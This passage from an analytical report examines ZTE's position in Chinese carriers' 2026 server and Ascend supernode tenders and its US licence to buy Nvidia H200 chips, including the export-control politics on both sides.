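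These orders are small compared with ZTE's computing business. Even if ZTE had won its whole package at China Telecom, the two general-server tenders of 2026 would bring it RMB 5.3 billion over about two years. Its computing revenue was about RMB 44 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Most of that must have come from other sales, including sales to internet companies and to the carriers outside these tenders.

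### The supernode tenders

In 2026 the carriers also began to buy supernodes in bulk. These orders are the closest to the frontier of AI, and they quickly grew larger than the tenders for ordinary servers.

| Buyer and month (2026) | Size | Value (RMB billion) | Average per card (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, April | 6,208 cards | 2.06 | 332,000 |
| China Mobile, August | 3,840 cards | 1.29 | 336,000 |
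| China Mobile, October | 20,480 cards, 448 switches, 82 storage sets | 11.6–11.7 | 569,000 |
| China Mobile, November (open) | 52,160 cards | About 30 (estimate) | – |
| China Telecom, November (open) | 5,248 servers, 374 switches, 110 storage sets | 25.8 (ceiling, with tax) | – |

In October, China Mobile paid an average of about as much per card as for two of its general-purpose servers. That average was 70% higher than in August, partly because it includes switches and storage. These can hardly explain the whole increase, because if the cards had cost the same as in August, the 530 switches and storage sets would have cost about RMB 9 million each, which is implausibly high for a switch. China Mobile called the October machines "new-generation" supernodes, so newer and more expensive accelerators probably account for much of the increase.

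Both earlier purchases were for Huawei Ascend supernodes, according to 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026). In August the winners were Yangtze Computing, the server maker Powerleader, Henan Kunlun and Huakun Zhenyu. Yangtze Computing won the order for half of the cards, and its final award exceeded RMB 700 million including tax, according to 证券时报's *超7亿元！长江计算中标中国移动人工智能超节点设备采购项目*.

Five companies split the 20,480 cards in the October tender: Huakun Zhenyu (6,144), Powerleader (5,120), Huaqi Zhihui (4,096), Baixin (3,072) and Digital China's Shenzhou Kuntai (2,048). ZTE, H3C and Inspur were not among the winners. 智东西 describes the five as partners in China's domestic computing ecosystem but does not name an accelerator. 中金在线 reports that Huaqi built its bid on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend accelerators. The other four most likely sell Ascend machines too, because all five won shares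 of the same tender at almost the same price.

The published results do not list losing bidders, so it is unclear whether ZTE bid and lost or did not bid. Losing on price or quality would count against ZTE's machines. But if the tender required Ascend chips, as the two earlier ones apparently did, ZTE's announced OEX supernodes with Enflame or MetaX chips could not have qualified.

### The role of Ascend partners

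Huawei's partners bid for these orders, then deliver and support the machines under their own brands, while Huawei supplies the chips and the software platform. Several partners can offer nearly identical machines, which would explain why their bids are so close. In the smaller package of the August tender, the two winners' bids differed by about RMB 580,000.

Huaqi's success suggests that access to this platform matters more than a long history in servers. Dahua, a surveillance camera maker, set up Huaqi in 2022, and four years later Huaqi won a fifth of China Mobile's October order. Dahua put the award at RMB 2.63 billion, which is a fifth of the bids plus tax. But Huaqi is not a typical newcomer, because China Mobile owns more than 5% of Dahua and the sale counts as a related-party transaction.

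Huawei has a reason not to supply ZTE, because the two compete directly in telecoms networks, but rivalry alone is a weak explanation. Yangtze Computing, one of the main sellers of Ascend servers, belongs to FiberHome, which competes with Huawei in optical network equipment. ZTE may also prefer not to build its AI business on a rival's chips, especially after investing in a supernode meant to work with accelerators from several makers.

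### How well the pattern holds

The tenders divide fairly clearly between x86-type servers and CUDA-compatible accelerators, where ZTE does well, and the largest AI orders, which go to companies that sell Ascend machines. Huakun Zhenyu's 30% share of the October tender was worth about RMB 3.5 billion before tax. That is more than ZTE won in China Mobile's entire general-server tender and four times what it won for inference servers.

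ZTE won its China Telecom package with Chinese processors, and the Kunlunxin accelerators in the inference tender were also Chinese. A carrier that replaces American chips can therefore still buy from ZTE, unless it specifies Huawei's platform.

In 2025 China Unicom sought 87,000 general-purpose servers, more than 90% of them domestic, on a budget of RMB 7.96 billion before tax. The Next Web reports that the vast majority used platforms from Huawei or Hygon, the Chinese maker of x86-compatible processors. ZTE could have competed for the Hygon machines, but these totals do not show which server makers won, so they neither confirm nor contradict the pattern.

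The carriers' existing data centres are better evidence that Ascend has no monopoly on their AI spending. China Mobile uses Biren's GPUs in Hohhot, and Cambricon, another Chinese accelerator maker, helped build its large cluster in Harbin, as MLex reports. A carrier data centre in Xining uses chips from Alibaba's T-Head, MetaX, Biren, Moore Threads and Enflame. Three of these companies are ZTE's partners in supernode development, so OEX has at least a potential market. But none of these examples involves a ZTE supernode, and China Mobile has favoured Ascend in its recent bulk orders.

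The two tenders still open in early December 2026 are much larger, together worth more than RMB 55 billion according to 东方财富网's *超节点招标密集落地 两大运营商超550亿元算力集采来袭* (2026). That sum adds China Telecom's price ceiling to an estimate for China Mobile based on October's prices, so the final awards could be lower. China Telecom's ceiling is about as large as its computing budget for 2026, although the contract also covers 2027. Including its second batch, China Mobile will have sought 82,688 supernode cards in a single year, not far short of the 100,000 in its plan for 2028.

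Bids for China Telecom's tender are due on 7 December. The tender covers one type of machine that scales to 1,024 cards and another that scales to 256. ZTE would need eight full OEX cabinets to reach the larger size. Only equipment makers may bid, and joint bids are excluded, so ZTE could not bid together with an accelerator company. If two companies win, they will divide the order roughly 70/30 or 60/40, so fewer suppliers would get a share than in China Mobile's five-way split.

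The winners must also pass a performance test of the assembled cluster, at their own expense, before they can deliver. This would be the first known test of a ZTE supernode by a large customer with billions of yuan at stake. China Mobile's second batch may be easier to enter because the company plans to choose six or seven winners, but a requirement for Ascend chips would again exclude the OEX machines ZTE has announced.

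## The 2026 US licence to buy Nvidia H200 chips

ZTE's strongest products in the carriers' tenders are x86 servers and CUDA-compatible AI servers. On 14 July 2026 Reuters reported that the US government had given ZTE Kangxun Telecom, a ZTE subsidiary, permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The report, which The Standard in Hong Kong ran as *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidias H200 chips documents show*, is based on documents and two unnamed sources.

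The same documents cleared the server maker Maginfra to buy H200s, and a subsidiary of the cloud company Kingsoft to use comparable AMD chips. The US government had already approved H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies by May. According to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, these included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, and distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn.

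The documents show that ZTE Kangxun had permission to buy the chips, but not that it ordered, paid for or received any. Reuters did not report a quantity or identify end users. ZTE, Nvidia and China's commerce ministry did not respond to its questions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, did not immediately reply.

Other companies' licences give little idea of how many chips ZTE may buy. The Next Web put the limit at 75,000 H200s per customer, but Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that licence data released by Congress in November show 150,000 chips approved for Tencent and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, 4,000 chips would cost ZTE about RMB 0.8 billion and 75,000 would cost RMB 15 billion. ZTE's computing business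 had revenue of RMB 44 billion in nine months, so the smaller purchase would hardly matter to it, while the larger would be a major expansion.

ZTE most likely wanted the chips for servers it would sell, which would make its customers the end users. ZTE Kangxun buys components for the group, and Maginfra is also a server maker.

### The 2018 ban and settlement

ZTE Kangxun is a surprising recipient because the Commerce Department had cut it off from American technology eight years earlier. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty to breaking US sanctions by shipping American equipment to Iran, and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, of which $300 million was suspended. The Commerce Department also suspended a seven-year ban on exports to the company, provided ZTE kept to the agreement.

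On 15 April 2018 the department activated the ban after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved. The order named ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped.

President Donald Trump's first administration then negotiated a new settlement, dated 8 June 2018. ZTE paid a fine of $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior management, and accepted, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by the department. The department lifted the ban on 13 July, after ZTE deposited the escrow money.

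The settlement includes a new ten-year ban, which the department suspended for a probation period that runs until June 2028. If ZTE breaks the terms before then, the department can activate the ban and take the $400 million. ZTE's annual reports have set out these conditions and the risk of a breach.

This gives ZTE more to lose than most H200 buyers. If a customer passed licensed chips to a military user and the department held ZTE responsible, ZTE could face a ban on American processors, network chips and design software as well as H200s. ZTE needs some of these parts for its servers with Chinese accelerators.

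US policy towards ZTE is also inconsistent, because the government has licensed advanced chips for a company that its telecoms regulator considers a threat. The Federal Communications Commission designated ZTE a national security threat in 2020 and no longer authorises new models of its equipment. However, the commission is concerned with ZTE equipment inside American networks, whereas export controls deal with American technology leaving the country.

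### Approval in Washington

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25% surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but now decides case by case under a rule described in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

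TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia must bring them into the United States, where the government collects the 25% as a tariff, before they can go on to China. Ferreira (2026) points out in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* that the US permits sales only up to the Hopper generation. Chinese buyers still cannot get a licence for Blackwell, the newer and much faster family.

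The rule also requires safeguards to stop blacklisted organisations and military users from using the chips remotely. These are harder to enforce for a server maker than for an internet company that runs its own data centres. If ZTE sells a server to a cloud company that rents it out, ZTE may never learn who is using it.

From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved about 879,000, or roughly a quarter. These figures may not include ZTE's licence, because Reuters described it in July as one of the latest.

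### Approval in Beijing

China's government has limited H200 purchases more than US licensing has. Early in 2026 it told technology companies to pause H200 orders, while the State Council, China's cabinet, pushed a review of the country's dependence on foreign suppliers. On 14 July, the day Reuters reported ZTE's licence, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

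The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, must approve every purchase. The Financial Times reported that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, and regulators wanted buyers to keep most of their chips outside the mainland, preferably in Hong Kong.

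Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the roughly 500,000 H200s that Nvidia was then holding, mostly for Chinese customers. Each draws up to 700 watts, so together they would need 350 megawatts before counting processors, switches and cooling. That would fill more than 17 of ZTE's 20-megawatt data centres. ZTE can build these quickly, but the grid still has to supply the power.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

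Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the halt came a week after Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as chief executive, and a day after Washington issued new export rules. Either event could explain the halt. So could the unsold stock in Hong Kong, since Nvidia would have little reason to send more chips while buyers cannot take the ones already there.

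### Whether ZTE has received any chips

There is no public evidence that ZTE has received any licensed H200s. ByteDance and Tencent are the only companies named in reports of deliveries, although Reuters later wrote that "several" large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each.

Nvidia's sales figures are consistent with sales to smaller buyers. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips. If only five or six internet companies received 10,000 each, others could have bought the remaining 20,000 to 30,000. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed price.

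ZTE's inventories do not show whether it bought H200s either. They rose by RMB 19 billion, or about $2.8 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. Even if ZTE had bought all of the 20,000 to 30,000 chips left for smaller buyers, they would have cost $600 million to $900 million at the same assumed price, less than a third of the increase. Most of the increase was therefore probably something else, such as memory, other chips or finished servers awaiting delivery.

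ZTE could also profit from the H200 without buying the chips itself. An internet company that receives 10,000 chips needs about 1,250 standard eight-chip servers, and it can ask a server maker to build them around its own chips. ByteDance is a ZTE customer, according to Omdia's Guang Yang, but nobody has reported who built the servers for its H200s.

### Nvidia and Chinese accelerators compared

ZTE lost access to Nvidia's H800 accelerator, which it used in its R6900 G5 server, when the US tightened its rules in October 2023 and banned the chip. In 2025 the US imposed new controls on the H20, a weaker successor. A server maker that designs a product around a permitted Nvidia chip can therefore lose its supply within a year or two.

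ZTE's alternatives to the H200 are Chinese accelerators. It uses Enflame's and MetaX's in OEX machines, and probably Kunlunxin's in some inference servers. Huawei's Ascend, which dominates the carriers' large orders, is the H200's main Chinese rival.

| | Nvidia H200 | Huawei Ascend 910C | Enflame and MetaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (petaflops) | About 0.99 | About 0.78 | No independent results in OEX |
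| Memory per accelerator | 141 GB | 128 GB | Varies by model |
| Software | CUDA | CANN | Each maker's own |
| Supply to ZTE | Licensed, but Nvidia has stopped shipping | No announced OEX machine | Announced OEX machines |
| Main political risk | Either government can block sales | US controls on chipmaking tools | US controls on chipmaking tools |

The H200 is about a quarter faster than the 910C at peak, in the number format used for the earlier comparison. It has a tenth more memory and reads it about 50% faster, at 4.8 terabytes per second against 3.2. Memory speed matters most in inference, because a chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new piece of text and often spends more time reading than calculating. The Next Web ranks the H200 below the H100, but the H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory.

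The advantage shrinks when a model needs many chips. Kimi K3 would need 50 H200s, by the same method that gave 55 Ascend 910Cs. The standard H200 server links only eight chips at full speed, so an operator would need seven servers joined by a slower network, whereas all 55 Ascend chips fit inside a single CloudMatrix384. ZTE probably couldn't link more H200s at full speed by putting them into OEX, because OEX is not reported to support Nvidia's NVLink.

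Software is a stronger reason to buy Nvidia, because programs written for CUDA run on an H200 without changes. Adapting them to a Chinese chip is a bigger burden for a company with many small programs than for one that runs a single large model on thousands of chips and can spread the cost across them.

Chinese chips are currently easier to obtain, whatever their weaknesses. Nvidia once held about 95% of China's market for advanced AI chips, but TrendForce reports that Huang described its share as effectively zero in April 2026. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that the August deliveries had come too late to win the market back from domestic chips.

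American policy still affects ZTE if it chooses Chinese accelerators. Their makers depend on factories that cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which limits both the number of chips they can produce and the speed of those chips. If the Commerce Department activated its suspended ban, ZTE would also have to find Chinese replacements for the American parts in the rest of its servers. It can already do this for processors, as in the C86 servers it sells to China Telecom.

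It makes sense for ZTE to treat the H200 as a supplement to Chinese accelerators. When both governments allow it, ZTE can sell H200 servers to customers who want CUDA. It can use Chinese accelerators in products that have to stay on sale for years. The carriers have even less reason to wait for Nvidia, since China Mobile plans to build its national AI network with only Chinese chips.

### The dispute over the licences

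Huang argued that selling to China keeps customers there dependent on American technology. Chinese engineers who write software for CUDA give their employers a reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips. If their employers cannot buy those chips, the engineers will write for CANN or another Chinese platform, which will improve with use and may later compete with CUDA abroad. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

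Critics in both parties reply that China lacks the chips themselves. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) summarises their fear that access to the chips will speed up China's work on weapons design, intelligence analysis and military modernisation. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" in negotiations with China. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, released the licence data in November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) alleges that some of Nvidia's requests relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling.

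Reuters found evidence that restricted end users can still get H200s. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on missiles and military aircraft and has been on a US blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for RMB 874,700. They were for its management school and are no military threat in themselves. But in January its cybersecurity school had also rented servers with eight H200s each, months before the first reported deliveries under US licences. Those chips must have reached their owner some other way, so this case is evidence about smuggling or offshore rental more than about the licences.

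There are also doubts about how well BIS checks buyers. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) reports that The New York Times found an empty building at the registered Beijing address of New Matrix, a company licensed to assemble H200 servers. The newspaper had raised similar questions about Maginfra in September. ZTE is a real manufacturer with audited accounts, so the doubt in its case is about where its servers would end up.

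Much of the dispute depends on whether an imported H200 replaces a Chinese accelerator or adds to the total. If Chinese chip makers can already sell everything they produce, imports give China more computing power and take little business from Nvidia's rivals, which supports the critics. If those makers have chips to spare, each H200 takes a sale from them and keeps a customer on CUDA, which supports Huang. Requests for 3.4 million chips in six months suggest a shortage, although buyers may have asked for more than they expected to get. To protect its domestic industry, Beijing has limited imports of chips that Chinese companies want, which suggests that its officials take Huang's argument seriously.

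The licence for ZTE fits both arguments. It would help ZTE, a large server maker, keep building machines for CUDA, as Nvidia wants. It would also make American officials rely on ZTE to report truthfully who uses the chips, eight years after they banned the company for making false statements to them.
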